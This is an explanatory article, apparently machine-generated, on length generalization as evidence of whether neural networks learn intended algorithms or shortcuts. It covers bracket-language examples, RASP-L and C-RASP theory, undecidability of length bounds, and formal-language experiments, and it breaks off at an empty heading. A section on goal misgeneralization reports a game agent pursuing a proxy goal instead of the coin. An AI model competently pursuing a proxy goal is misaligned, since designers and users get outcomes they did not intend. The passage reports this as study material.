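# Length Generalization as Evidence of Whether Neural Networks Learn the Intended Algorithm or a Shortcut

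## Why longer inputs are used to test what a network has learned

Length generalization is correct performance on inputs longer than any in a system's training data. Researchers study it mainly in neural networks, and mainly on tasks with an exact rule, such as adding two numbers, sorting a list, or computing parity (whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even or odd number of 1s). A few lines of ordinary code can compute the correct answer to these tasks at any length. Networks often master them at short lengths but fail at longer ones. For example, a network trained on ten-digit sums may answer every new ten-digit sum correctly but get most twenty-digit sums wrong.

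Schoolbook addition works the same way however long the numbers are. If a network adds short numbers correctly but fails on longer ones, this is usually taken to mean that it learned something other than addition that happens to give the right answers for short numbers. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, call length generalization "a natural test" of whether a model has robustly learned the patterns underlying its data. The test is harder to interpret than it looks.

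### Networks, training and length

A neural network's output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly runs the network on examples with known answers and changes the weights slightly to bring the outputs closer to those answers. The designers want the network to learn an intended rule, which is an input-output function defined for every input length. They do not program this rule into the network, and the training procedure has only examples of it. A new example is in distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out of distribution if it comes from a different source, such as one that produces much longer inputs.

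Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) describes length generalization as often quite sensitive to the starting weights and to the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights.

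Studies of length generalization often use two network designs, recurrent networks and transformers. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, applying the same step to each symbol and updating a state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory. A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes the positions of a sequence in parallel. It has a fixed number of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention gives every position information from other positions, weighting some more than others. Attention alone captures little about order, so most transformers add a positional encoding, a signal that marks the position of each token (a symbol, word or piece of a word).

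There is reason to expect a recurrent network to work at lengths outside its training, since it can repeat the same step indefinitely. *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2024) points out that, leaving positional encodings aside, a transformer's fixed weights also define a function on sequences of every length. The paper's first example is counting, where the prompt gives two numbers and the network has to write out every number from the first to the second. The network can do this by finding the two numbers in the prompt, looking at the last number written, stopping if it is the end point, and otherwise writing the next one. None of these steps depends on the length of the sequence. A transformer trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly at 100, and Zhou and colleagues found evidence that their trained networks carry out this procedure.

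A network can learn a rule from short examples and apply it to long ones. A simple case shows why the short examples cannot establish whether a given network has done so.

### Two rules that agree on every short string

A string of opening and closing brackets is balanced if every opening bracket can be paired with a later closing bracket, with no brackets left over. For example, `(())()` is balanced, but `())(` is not. The set of balanced strings is a standard example of a formal language, which is a set of strings with an exact membership rule.

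Rule A accepts a string if it is balanced. Rule B accepts a string if it is balanced and its brackets nest at most four deep. To break the limit in rule B a string needs five brackets open at once, and those five need five closing brackets, so the shortest balanced string that rule B rejects has ten symbols. On every string of eight symbols or fewer, all 510 of them, the two rules give the same verdict. (No string of odd length is balanced, so nine symbols add nothing.)

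Suppose a network trains on all 510 strings with their correct labels and learns to label every one correctly. The data set is the same whether the designers intended rule A or rule B, so a training procedure that uses only this data and a fixed seed produces the same network in both cases. That network can match at most one of the two rules, and more training on the same strings does not remove the ambiguity. Because the data fit both rules equally well, the network's design, the training procedure and the seed determine which rule it learns, if either. Zhou and colleagues conjecture, for instance, that transformers tend to learn the solution with the shortest program in RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's.

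A shortcut is a solution that matches the intended rule on inputs like those in training but departs from it elsewhere. Whether a learned rule is a shortcut therefore depends on what the designers intended. If they wanted rule A, a network that learned rule B has learned a shortcut. The reverse is true if they wanted rule B, perhaps because some later piece of software handles only four levels.

Finding out which rule the network learned requires a separating input, an input on which the two rules give different answers. A longer string is the obvious thing to try. How well that works depends on how many longer strings separate the rules, which can be counted exactly in this case. The counts come from two entries in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). *Catalan numbers* gives the counts for rule A. *Number of set partitions with at most 3 blocks*, a sequence that also counts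 balanced strings of limited depth, gives the counts for rule B.

| Length | Balanced strings (rule A) | Nested at most four deep (rule B) | Separating strings | Share of balanced strings that separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 42 | 41 | 1 | 2.4% |
| 12 | 132 | 122 | 10 | 7.6% |
| 14 | 429 | 365 | 64 | 15% |
| 16 | 1,430 | 1,094 | 336 | 23% |
| 20 | 16,796 | 9,842 | 6,954 | 41% |
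| 40 | 6,564,120,420 | 581,130,734 | 5,982,989,686 | 91% |

At length 10, the only separating string is `((((()))))`. A tester who draws 100 balanced strings of that length at random has about a 9% chance of missing it. If the string does appear, a rule-B network will probably score 97% or 98%, which looks like the score of a network that learned rule A and makes occasional errors. At length 12, there are ten separating strings, one of them six deep and nine of them five deep, and a rule-B network still scores above 92%. The gap becomes hard to miss only at about twice the training length and beyond.

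The way the tester draws the strings matters as much as their length. Most random bracket strings are unbalanced, and both rules reject those. Separating strings make up at most about 0.7% of all possible strings of a given length, with the peak around length 24, so a network using rule B would score above 99% on uniformly random strings of any length.

Training on longer strings moves the difficulty to greater lengths but does not remove it. If the training data includes every string of up to 100 symbols and rule B caps the nesting at fifty, the two rules first disagree at length 102, on a single balanced string out of more than 10²⁷. At length 200, twice the training length, they disagree on fewer than one balanced string in a billion. At length 1,000 they still disagree on only about one in eleven, because the depth of random balanced strings grows much more slowly than their length. A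 network with this cap would therefore get about 91% of random balanced strings right at ten times its training length.

Real networks face choices of this kind. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes a training set of a million bracket strings that fits two rules at once. One rule requires proper nesting, and the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Half the strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither. The set excludes strings such as `))((`, which satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule. *Patterning* (2026) reports that independently trained networks cluster around the two solutions on the same task, where either rule allows perfect training accuracy. Only the excluded strings show which rule a given network follows. Those strings can be short, but testing on longer inputs is one way to find them if they become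 more common as length increases.

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers from a fixed range. Some of the networks sorted random lists perfectly but could not sort a shuffled run of consecutive numbers, even a short one. Random lists of 16 rarely look like that, but longer lists fill more of the range, so closely spaced numbers become normal. These networks fail on long lists because of a weakness they already had at the training length.

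### Function, algorithm and execution

A poor score on longer inputs can have quite different causes, and so can a good one. The bracket example was about the function a network computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. A network that learned rule B when its designers wanted rule A computes the wrong function.

An algorithm is a step-by-step way of computing a function, and the same function usually has several. One algorithm for rule A reads the string from left to right and keeps a counter, adding one at each opening bracket and subtracting one at each closing bracket. It rejects the string if the counter ever drops below zero or ends above zero. Another algorithm repeatedly deletes an adjacent pair `()` until no pair remains, and accepts if nothing is left. The two algorithms share almost no steps, but they accept exactly the same strings at every length, so they can't be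 told apart by their answers to any set of test questions.

Cognitive scientists have long made this distinction. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply to language models the neuroscientist David Marr's scheme, which separates the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes the algorithm as the hardest of these levels to establish, and as difficult, though not necessarily impossible, to infer from behaviour alone.

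Networks can reach correct answers by methods nobody planned. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum roughly while another computes the last digit exactly, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one, so its explanation is not a reliable guide to the algorithm it used.

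Evidence about which algorithm a network uses has to come from inside the network. One common method is ablation, which means disabling or removing a part to see what stops working. When Gatmiry and colleagues disabled the second attention layer of their sorting networks, some still sorted random lists perfectly while others dropped to near-zero accuracy, although all had been equally good before. Researchers can still disagree about how to interpret what they find inside a network. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described two algorithms in networks that add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. One adds angles, as the hand of a clock does, and the other averages two points on a circle and works out which slice of the circle's interior contains the average. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues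 (2025) compared whole groups of neurons across hundreds of such circuits and concluded that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm. The claim that a network learned a different algorithm therefore depends on how finely one distinguishes algorithms, unlike the claim that it gives a different answer on a particular string.

A system can also have the right procedure but carry it out unreliably. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and the system never corrects an error, it completes a task of *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ. At 99% per step, it completes ten steps about 90% of the time and a hundred steps about 37% of the time. The longest task it completes with probability *s* has about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, or 69 steps when *s* is 50% and *p* is 99%. Its accuracy will collapse on a long test even though its procedure does not change with length.

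Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task in which models could fail only at execution. They gave language models a small dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% on the whole task within 15 turns when it had to answer without a chain of thought (intermediate steps written out before the answer). Sinha and colleagues argue that people have mistaken such failures for an inability to reason. They also found that accuracy per step fell as the task went on, so the simple formula does not describe their models well. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline rather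 than an established law.

The pattern of errors can separate bad execution from a wrong function, which an overall score often cannot. A network that follows rule B gets shallow strings right at any length and wrongly rejects every balanced string that goes deeper than four. A network that counts brackets without a cap but slips on one symbol in a thousand makes errors on shallow and deep strings alike. If a single slip spoils the answer, it scores 99% at length 10, 96% at length 40 and 61% at length 500. A network with fixed weights always computes some function, slips included, so calling it "the right procedure with errors" is a judgement about which description is simplest, and researchers cannot avoid making it. Zhou and colleagues look for a good approximation of the correct algorithm, because they do not expect their transformers to match it on every possible input, given limited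 numerical precision and noise in training.

### Two inferences

Researchers treat success on longer inputs as evidence that a network has learned the intended algorithm, and failure as evidence that it has learned a shortcut. Zhou and colleagues describe length generalization as "a proxy for whether the model has learned the correct problem-solving strategy".

When a network fails on longer inputs, one inference is that it learned a shortcut. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) tested transformers on bracket strings around 16 times the training length and concluded that the poor results imply "that the models do not correctly identify the parsing algorithm". *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) uses a similar result in an old dispute over whether neural networks can apply a rule systematically. The network had trained on rules with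 lengths from 2 to 8 and could not copy a string a number of times outside that range, a failure the paper introduces with the words "perhaps most damningly". In the same experiments, when the researchers left length 4 out of training, the network became unreliable at length 4 as well, so its trouble was with unfamiliar lengths and not only longer ones.

A failure on longer inputs shows only that the network's answers differ from those of the intended rule on those inputs. To conclude that the network learned a shortcut, one must also show that the errors come from the solution it learned. A network could also score poorly because it executes the intended algorithm unreliably, or because longer inputs use positional encoding values that never occurred in training.

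Conversely, success on longer inputs can be taken as evidence that a network learned the algorithm. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a recurrent network that reads a stream of 0s and 1s and reports the parity so far. After training only on short strings, it keeps predicting correctly as the stream goes on, "suggesting it has somehow learned a computational algorithm". This evidence is fairly strong, because a different rule is unlikely to predict every label in an endless parity stream. But even when a network computes the right function, identifying its algorithm still requires evidence from inside the network, and on many tasks even the function is in doubt.

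The Neural GPU, a network design from 2015, is the standard example of how success on longer inputs can mislead. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) recounts how it handled random binary sums 100 times longer than those in its training, but later tests found failures on sums with long carries. In binary addition, a carry passes through a position only if the two digits there differ, which happens half the time for random numbers. The chance that a carry from any given starting point passes through twenty positions in a row is therefore about one in a million. Even very long random sums contain mostly short carries, so testing on them can miss the Neural GPU's failures, just as testing on shallow strings can miss those of a network that follows rule B.

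### From rules to goals

People who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, are interested in this question because they face the same problem with goals instead of rules. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. In a capability failure, the system performs badly in the new situation and doesn't competently follow any other rule or goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a game-playing agent trained on levels where a coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the right and mostly ignored it.

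"Get to the right-hand end" was a proxy for "get the coin", meaning a goal that produces the same behavior as the intended one during training but can produce different behavior later. Langosco and colleagues conclude that training a system on an objective does not guarantee that the system will pursue it. They also think a system that competently pursues the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, which causes accidents, because it can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

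The bracket rules have the same structure, but the intended rule has an exact definition at every length, so a researcher can list and count the separating inputs, which nobody can do for a goal like "be helpful". The parallel is limited because a bracket classifier has no goals, and Langosco and colleagues note that capability failures and goal failures are hard to separate outside reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a system acts in an environment and receives rewards. A failure on long inputs resembles goal misgeneralization only if the network is following some other rule well. A network that has merely lost count is closer to a capability failure, though it can get the same low score.

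## What theory says short training inputs can determine

In the bracket example, two rules fit the 510 training strings, and the network's design and training determined which one it learned. Theorists have asked which rule transformers tend to learn in such cases, and how long the training inputs must be before only one rule fits. They make these questions precise by treating the candidate rules as programs, because a program applies to inputs of every length and has a definite size.

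### A programming language for transformers

Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP in 2021 as a small language for describing what a transformer can compute. A RASP program turns one sequence into another of the same length, without loops or branches. A line of the program either changes every position separately or lets every position select some of the others and average the values it finds there, as attention does. Zhou and colleagues give a one-line program that checks whether every bit in a string is 1:

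`kqv(x, full(x, 0), full(x, 0), equals, default=1)`

The operation `kqv` represents attention. Here, at each position, it checks the bits up to and including that position and returns 0 if any of them is 0, or the default value, 1, if none is. On the string 1101, it returns 1, 1, 0 and 0 at the four positions, and the last value is the answer for the whole string. The line doesn't refer to length, so it works for 20 bits or 2,000.

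RASP also allows operations that a transformer could represent but would struggle to learn. Zhou and colleagues designed RASP-L to leave these out. It uses only small whole numbers, and its programs can compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one but can't do other arithmetic on positions. Halving a position number, for example, is trivial in ordinary code, but positional encodings that let a transformer do it up to position 20 have no natural extension to position 50.

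### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer that fits its training data will probably length-generalize if one transformer can do the task at all lengths, the task has a simple RASP-L program, and the training data rule out every shorter RASP-L program that gives wrong answers on other inputs. They tested the conjecture on seven tasks, then rewrote two of the hard ones so that short programs could solve them.

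| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Longest training input | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Yes | 60 | Near perfect up to 150 |
| Most frequent symbol | Yes | 10 | Median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
| Copying, no symbol repeated | Yes | 40 | Perfect at 50 |
| Sorting | Yes | 35 | Strong at 50 |
| Copying a string of two symbols | None found | Various | Fails at 50 |
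| Addition | None found | Various | Chance level at 5 or more tokens beyond training |
| Parity | None found | Various | Chance level at 5 or more tokens beyond training |
| Addition, answer reversed and digits labelled | Yes | Just over 40 | Most runs perfect at 50 |
| Parity, running tally written out | Yes | 40 | All runs perfect at 50 |

The last two rows are the most persuasive, because the conjecture predicted the effect of a change before anyone made it. A network that writes the answer to a sum from the last digit backwards can work out each carry from the digit it has just written. If the digits are labeled, it doesn't have to calculate their positions. With labels and the usual digit order, networks handled longer random sums but failed on sums with the longest possible chains of carries, such as 381 + 619. They improved once the training data contained chains of every length, as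 the condition on training data would suggest.

In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer on strings of a single length, 20 bits, to say whether every bit was 1. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so the data also fitted the rule "the first 15 bits are 1". When tested on strings with a 0 among the last five bits, the transformer was right every time. Checking every bit takes one line of RASP-L and ignoring five of them takes more, so a preference for short programs predicts this result. An earlier theory, that networks learn the polynomial of lowest degree that fits the data, predicts that the transformer would learn the 15-bit rule instead.

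Several of the successes are limited evidence because they involve inputs only 25% to 45% longer than those in training, and the bracket counts showed that two similar rules rarely give different answers on inputs only that much longer. "None found" means that the researchers could not write a short program, which does not prove that none exists. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that finding the shortest program for a data set is probably intractable, so they cannot say in advance how varied the training data must be. A supporter of the conjecture can therefore blame almost any failure on insufficiently varied data.

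### A test on generated tasks

In *Beyond Memorization*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, Cheng (2025) tested the conjecture on tasks generated by software. The software combined RASP-L operations into programs on strings of 0s and 1s and kept only the shortest program for each behaviour, which gave 1,382 tasks. Cheng trained six-layer transformers on 137 of them. The networks were almost perfect at familiar lengths but scored close to zero on longer strings. In 13% of cases, they produced the right symbols but did not stop at the right point. Cheng concluded that the conjecture does not extend beyond carefully handcrafted tasks.

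Defenders of the conjecture can reasonably reply that it concerns programs that produce the next token, while Cheng's programs describe a whole output sequence at once. The shortest of Cheng's programs returns its input. A network that writes this output one symbol at a time must keep track of its place in a string of 0s and 1s, so the task is the same as copying with repeated symbols, which Zhou and colleagues had listed among the tasks where length generalization should fail. The output format also made a large difference in Cheng's own comparison. A network that had to output the most frequent symbol just once scored 92% at lengths of 91 to 100. A network that had to repeat that symbol as many times as the input was long scored 0%, but it scored 90% when Cheng supplied the correct output length.

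Defenders could also object to Cheng's training, which used one group of settings for every task, while Zhou and colleagues adjusted theirs. One chapter of the thesis gives the training lengths as 21 to 30, but the results treat lengths up to 20 as familiar. If the range covered only ten lengths, that could explain some failures, since Zhou and colleagues saw no generalization on counting when all training sequences had the same length. The printed code also lets a position select later positions, which RASP-L forbids.

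These objections make the thesis a weaker refutation of the conjecture, but they also narrow the conjecture, since a short program is not enough if the network must output the result in an awkward format. Someone has to write the next-token program for each task by hand, a step Cheng could not automate, so the direct support for the conjecture still comes from tasks that researchers chose.

### From conjecture to theorem

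RASP-L never had a complete formal definition, so nobody could prove that a task had no RASP-L program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a precisely defined formalism and proved a version of the conjecture.

Their theorem concerns an idealized learner. At stage *n*, the learner is given the correct output for every input of length up to *n*/2. Among all transformers with room for *n* symbols that reproduce those outputs exactly, it picks one whose penalty is within 1/*n* of the lowest possible. The penalty adds up the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, and measures of the weights' size (their norms). It also includes a term for attention that depends only on the distance between two positions, summed over all distances. Positions far apart never occur together in short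 inputs, so without this term a network could contain links between them that cause errors only on longer inputs.

The learner picks a different network at every stage, each with more positional encodings than the last. To compare these networks, Huang and colleagues define a limit transformer, a purely theoretical model that accepts inputs of any length. The limit transformers that matter for the theorem can use position in only two ways. Their positional encodings repeat with a fixed period (odd, even, odd, even, for example), and their attention can give more weight to positions at particular distances within a fixed range.

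The theorem is that a limit transformer of this kind can compute the task if and only if the learner's penalty stays below some bound and, from some stage *N*₀ onwards, every network the learner picks is correct at all lengths up to *n*, twice the length it has seen. The proof relies mainly on the fact that a bounded penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Separating inputs eventually rule out every wrong algorithm, and from then on the learner can pick only correct ones.

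Huang and colleagues show that every program in C-RASP, a language built around counting, translates into a limit transformer. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far where some condition holds, add and subtract such counts, and compare the results. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* gives a program for brackets nested at most four deep. It checks that the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets stays between 0 and 4 and ends at 0. This is the counter method for balanced brackets with a cap added, and removing the cap gives a program for balanced brackets of any depth. Both bracket rules therefore have short C-RASP programs, and the idealized learner would eventually find whichever rule the designers intended.

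No C-RASP program computes parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a string is even or odd. C-RASP can count the 1s but has no operation for the remainder after dividing by two. The result of a comparison such as "at least five 1s" changes only once as the count grows, while parity changes with every additional 1, so a fixed number of comparisons cannot compute parity for long strings. This is only the intuition, and the proof also covers programs that count the results of other counts. Repeating positional encodings let a program determine whether a string's length is even, because the encoding of the last position gives the answer, but they do not help with parity because the 1s can be anywhere.

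These limit transformers also cannot copy arbitrary strings or add long numbers. Huang and colleagues split an input in half and ask how many bits of information about the first half are needed to process the second. For limit transformers, that number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, because attention to distant positions passes on little more than totals. Copying an arbitrary string of 0s and 1s requires every bit of the first half.

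Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 8 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages at lengths up to 50. As the theory predicted, the transformers generally succeeded at lengths 101 to 150 on tasks for which the researchers had found a C-RASP program and failed on the others. However, the researchers had searched for training settings that worked well at lengths up to 100, so the successes show that a network can generalize on these tasks, not that a typical one will. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (2026) used the same three length ranges and again found near-perfect results on sorting and majority (whether one symbol outnumbers the other), but accuracy on many other tasks fell at the longer lengths. Accuracy on parity was low even at the training lengths, so those networks had failed to fit the task rather than learned a shortcut that only longer strings would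 expose.

Real training does not meet the theorem's assumptions. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts weights in small steps using a sample of the short inputs, and does not search all transformers for the lowest penalty. Standard training also omits this penalty, although Huang and colleagues argue that the usual starting weights in wide networks keep its distance term small. The theorem covers only transformers that learn a separate encoding for each position or use no position encoding, not other common schemes. It also gives no value for *N*₀, which could be small or in the millions.

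### How long is long enough

Chen and colleagues set out to calculate the unknown threshold. They define the length complexity of a class of programs at size *c* as the smallest length *n* such that any two programs of size at most *c* that compute different functions give different outputs on some string of length *n* or less. If the training data include only shorter strings, two programs that compute different functions may both fit the data, as the bracket rules did. If the data include every string up to length *n*, a learner that returns the smallest program fitting the data will always be right. No learner can guarantee success with only shorter strings.

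The simplest case is a finite automaton, which reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. Chen and colleagues show that strings up to length 2*c* − 2 are enough to tell apart any two automata with at most *c* states. An automaton for brackets nested at most four deep needs six states, one for each depth from zero to four and one for rejection, and a limit of five needs seven. The formula gives 12 for seven states, and these two rules first differ on strings of length 10.

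Parity needs only two states, so a learner restricted to two-state automata can identify it from labeled examples of the seven binary strings with at most two symbols, including the empty string. The theorem for transformers, by contrast, gives no guarantee for parity at any training length. How much short inputs determine depends heavily on which programs the learner can choose from and how it ranks them.

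For some classes of programs, no formula can give an upper limit on length complexity. Chen and colleagues prove that one can compute such a limit if and only if one can decide whether two programs in the class compute the same function. Given a limit, one could decide this by running both programs on every string up to that length. Conversely, given a method for recognizing equivalent programs, one could list all pairs up to size *c*, discard the equivalent ones, and search for a string that separates each remaining pair. Deciding equivalence is impossible for context-free grammars, a standard way of describing nested structures, so their length complexity has no computable upper limit. The smallest-program learner still eventually finds a correct program, by a result Gold proved in 1967, but nobody can calculate in advance when it will.

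Chen and colleagues did find limits on the required training length for simple parts of C-RASP. The one-layer programs they study accept a string of 0s and 1s if *a* times the number of 1s exceeds *b* times the length plus *d*. Majority is the case *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *d* = 0. If none of the constants exceeds *T* in size, strings of length proportional to *T*² are enough to tell any two such programs apart. Two programs' thresholds for the number of 1s can grow with string length at rates that differ by only about 1/*T*², and the string must be long enough for a whole number of 1s to fall between them. For a restricted kind of two-layer program that combines *K* first-layer tests, the limit is *T* raised to a power proportional to *K*.

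Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, worked with limit transformers directly. For any long string, their proofs construct a short one on which each of two given networks produces nearly the same output as on the long one. Two networks that agree on all short strings must therefore nearly agree on long ones. For one-layer networks, the short string only has to preserve the proportions of the symbols that receive attention.

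Once inputs are long enough for attention to settle on the highest-scoring positions, the resulting limit for one-layer networks grows polynomially with the size of the weights, the number of distinct symbols, the period of the positional encodings and the accuracy required. The powers are high enough that with two symbols, a period of 2, a local range of one position, a weight measure of 10 and an error of 0.1, the main term is about 82 million symbols before any constant factor. In experiments with one-layer and two-layer transformers, Izzo and colleagues found that error levelled off as test strings grew, and did so at a lower level after training on longer strings. These experiments support the predicted trends, but they do not support using the formula to estimate how much training a particular network needs.

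Researchers usually measure average accuracy on random inputs instead of checking every string. Izzo and colleagues also prove a limit for average error, but only when long and short strings come from similar sources. Without this condition, strings above some arbitrarily large length might contain symbols that never appear in shorter ones.

### Why there is no general formula

Chen and colleagues left open whether C-RASP as a whole has a computable limit. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that it does not, even for programs of depth two, which can count the results of other counts but cannot nest counts more deeply. The bracket program above has depth two.

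The proof turns Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations to be solved in whole numbers, into C-RASP programs. In 1970, Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Diophantine equation has a solution. Every such equation breaks down into small ones of the forms *x* = *c*, *x* + *y* = *z* and *x* · *y* = *z*. A string can represent the variables' values by the number of times each letter occurs. C-RASP can then easily check the first two forms by testing whether the number of x's is *c*, or whether the total number of x's and y's equals the number of z's.

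Multiplication needs a trick. To represent 2 · 3 = 6, the string starts with two x's and continues with three identical blocks:

`xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY`

The spaces are only for legibility. The string contains two x's, three y's and six z's. A C-RASP program cannot multiply, but it can check that every block has the right size. At each `y` it checks that the number of z's so far minus the number of Z's equals the number of x's, and at each `Y` it checks that the z and Z counts are equal. A few more checks ensure that the letters are in order. To combine several equations, the program reads their strings in sequence, separated by markers, and checks that each variable has the same value throughout.

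The finished program accepts some string if and only if the original equation has a solution. A method for deciding whether a C-RASP program accepts any string would therefore decide whether a Diophantine equation has a solution, which is impossible. Deciding whether two programs are equivalent is at least as hard, because a program accepts no strings exactly when it is equivalent to one that rejects everything. The result of Chen and colleagues then implies that length complexity has no computable upper bound.

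A short C-RASP program can agree with a program that rejects everything on all strings of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ symbols. One example is a program for the equation *x*² − 61*y*² = 1 with *y* > 0. The smallest solution has *x* = 1,766,319,049, and any string the program accepts must contain at least *x*² copies of some letter.

The earlier limits still hold because they apply to narrower classes of programs and networks. The two-layer programs that Chen and colleagues studied cannot use a constant, as in "at most 4", so they cannot express a maximum bracket depth. The two-layer networks that Izzo and colleagues analyzed must respond smoothly to small changes, while known ways of running C-RASP programs on a transformer need abrupt responses.

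Computers store numbers with limited precision, which changes the result. A transformer that rounds to a fixed number of bits, even inside attention, can count up to some threshold but cannot compare two counts that grow without limit. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that such networks have a computable length complexity, and that it is exponential in their size. An exponential length is sometimes unavoidable, because a program that accepts only strings with exactly *n* a's can store *n* in binary. If *n* is a 30-bit number, the shortest accepted string can be about a billion characters long.

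### What this means for a passed test

Suppose a network gives the right answer on every string up to some length. This proves that it computes the intended rule only if that length is at least the length complexity of a class that contains both the rule and the network. No general method can compute the length complexity for networks without fixed precision. For fixed-precision networks, it is exponential in the size of the network, which may have millions of weights. Even when the length complexity is small, testing every string soon becomes impractical. For automata with 20 states it is 38 symbols, and there are about 550 billion strings of 0s and 1s up to that length.

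These are worst cases, and they come from programs clearly unlike sorting or majority. No algorithm can compare all pairs of programs, but a particular pair can still be easy to compare, as the bracket rules show. A researcher can list the shortcuts that seem plausible for a task, find inputs where each gives a different answer from the intended rule, and test the network on those inputs. Passing these tests rules out the listed shortcuts, but the network could still be using one that nobody thought of.

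The theorems also do not describe gradient descent. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* argues that its setting is a best case, with every short example available and fitted perfectly, so length generalization can only be harder in real training. This is right for a guarantee that must cover every possible target, but gradient descent could still do well on the tasks people care about and badly on disguised equations. If training favours short programs, as the RASP-L conjecture proposes, then the size of the intended rule's program matters, not the size of the whole network, and for many tasks that program is a few lines long. Experiments are needed to test whether training has this preference.

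The same paper suggests that networks may eventually fail as inputs grow partly because extremely long strings are needed, but this is doubtful for simple tasks. Among one-layer programs of the kind Chen and colleagues studied, with constants no larger than 2, strings of about ten symbols are enough to single out majority. Training on majority at lengths up to 50 therefore rules out every other program of that kind and size. If the network still fails at length 500, either training found a larger program or the network doesn't reliably carry out what it learned.

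## Experiments on formal languages and automata

Experiments test what networks learn in ordinary training, whereas the theorems describe an idealized learner that always finds the best-fitting program. Formal languages suit these experiments because a short program can generate any number of strings and check every answer. Researchers usually train a randomly initialized network on strings up to some maximum length, check that it does well on new strings of the same lengths, and then test it on strings several times longer.

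### Early results by task and architecture

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, compared small transformers with LSTMs, recurrent networks whose learned gates control what enters and leaves their memory. They trained the networks on 27 languages, mostly at lengths up to 50. At every position the network had to predict all the symbols that could legally come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right. On parity, the LSTMs scored 100% at lengths just beyond those used in training. The transformers scored 69% at the training lengths and 0% just beyond them.

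Transformers without positional encodings generalized well to longer strings of ordinary balanced brackets (rule A from the opening example). On brackets nested at most four deep (rule B), transformers with positional encodings scored 90% at the training lengths and 3% in the next range of lengths, while LSTMs again scored 100%. Transformers without positional encodings could not represent rule B. In a run of opening brackets, their attention averages identical vectors, so the output after the fourth bracket is the same as after the first, and the network can't reject a fifth bracket while allowing a second.

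Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger study, with 20,910 networks and 15 tasks, in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the memory a machine needs to recognize them. Regular languages need only a fixed number of states. Context-free languages may also need a stack, which can grow without limit but gives access only to its top item. Context-sensitive languages may need a tape, which the machine can move along in both directions. The study tested the usual network designs as well as recurrent networks with an added stack or tape.

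Delétang and colleagues trained the networks to produce an output string from inputs of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols. They measured the share of output symbols that were correct, took the best score from ten seeds, and counted a score of at least 90% as a success.

| Network | Regular tasks solved (of 4) | Context-free tasks solved (of 4) | Context-sensitive tasks solved (of 7) |
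|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Recurrent network with a stack | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Recurrent network with a tape | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Transformer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Recurrent networks roughly followed the hierarchy, solving harder classes as they gained memory. Transformers did not. They could sort numbers from a small range, which is formally a context-sensitive task but mainly requires counting, yet they scored 52% on parity, where guessing gives 50%. (This is the same failure as the 0% in the earlier study, which required a right answer at every position of the string.)

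Delétang and colleagues regard success at lengths up to 500 as strong evidence that a network has learned the correct algorithm. They acknowledge that such a test cannot establish correctness at every length, and that a failure shows only that their training procedure did not find a solution.

### Changing the task and the score

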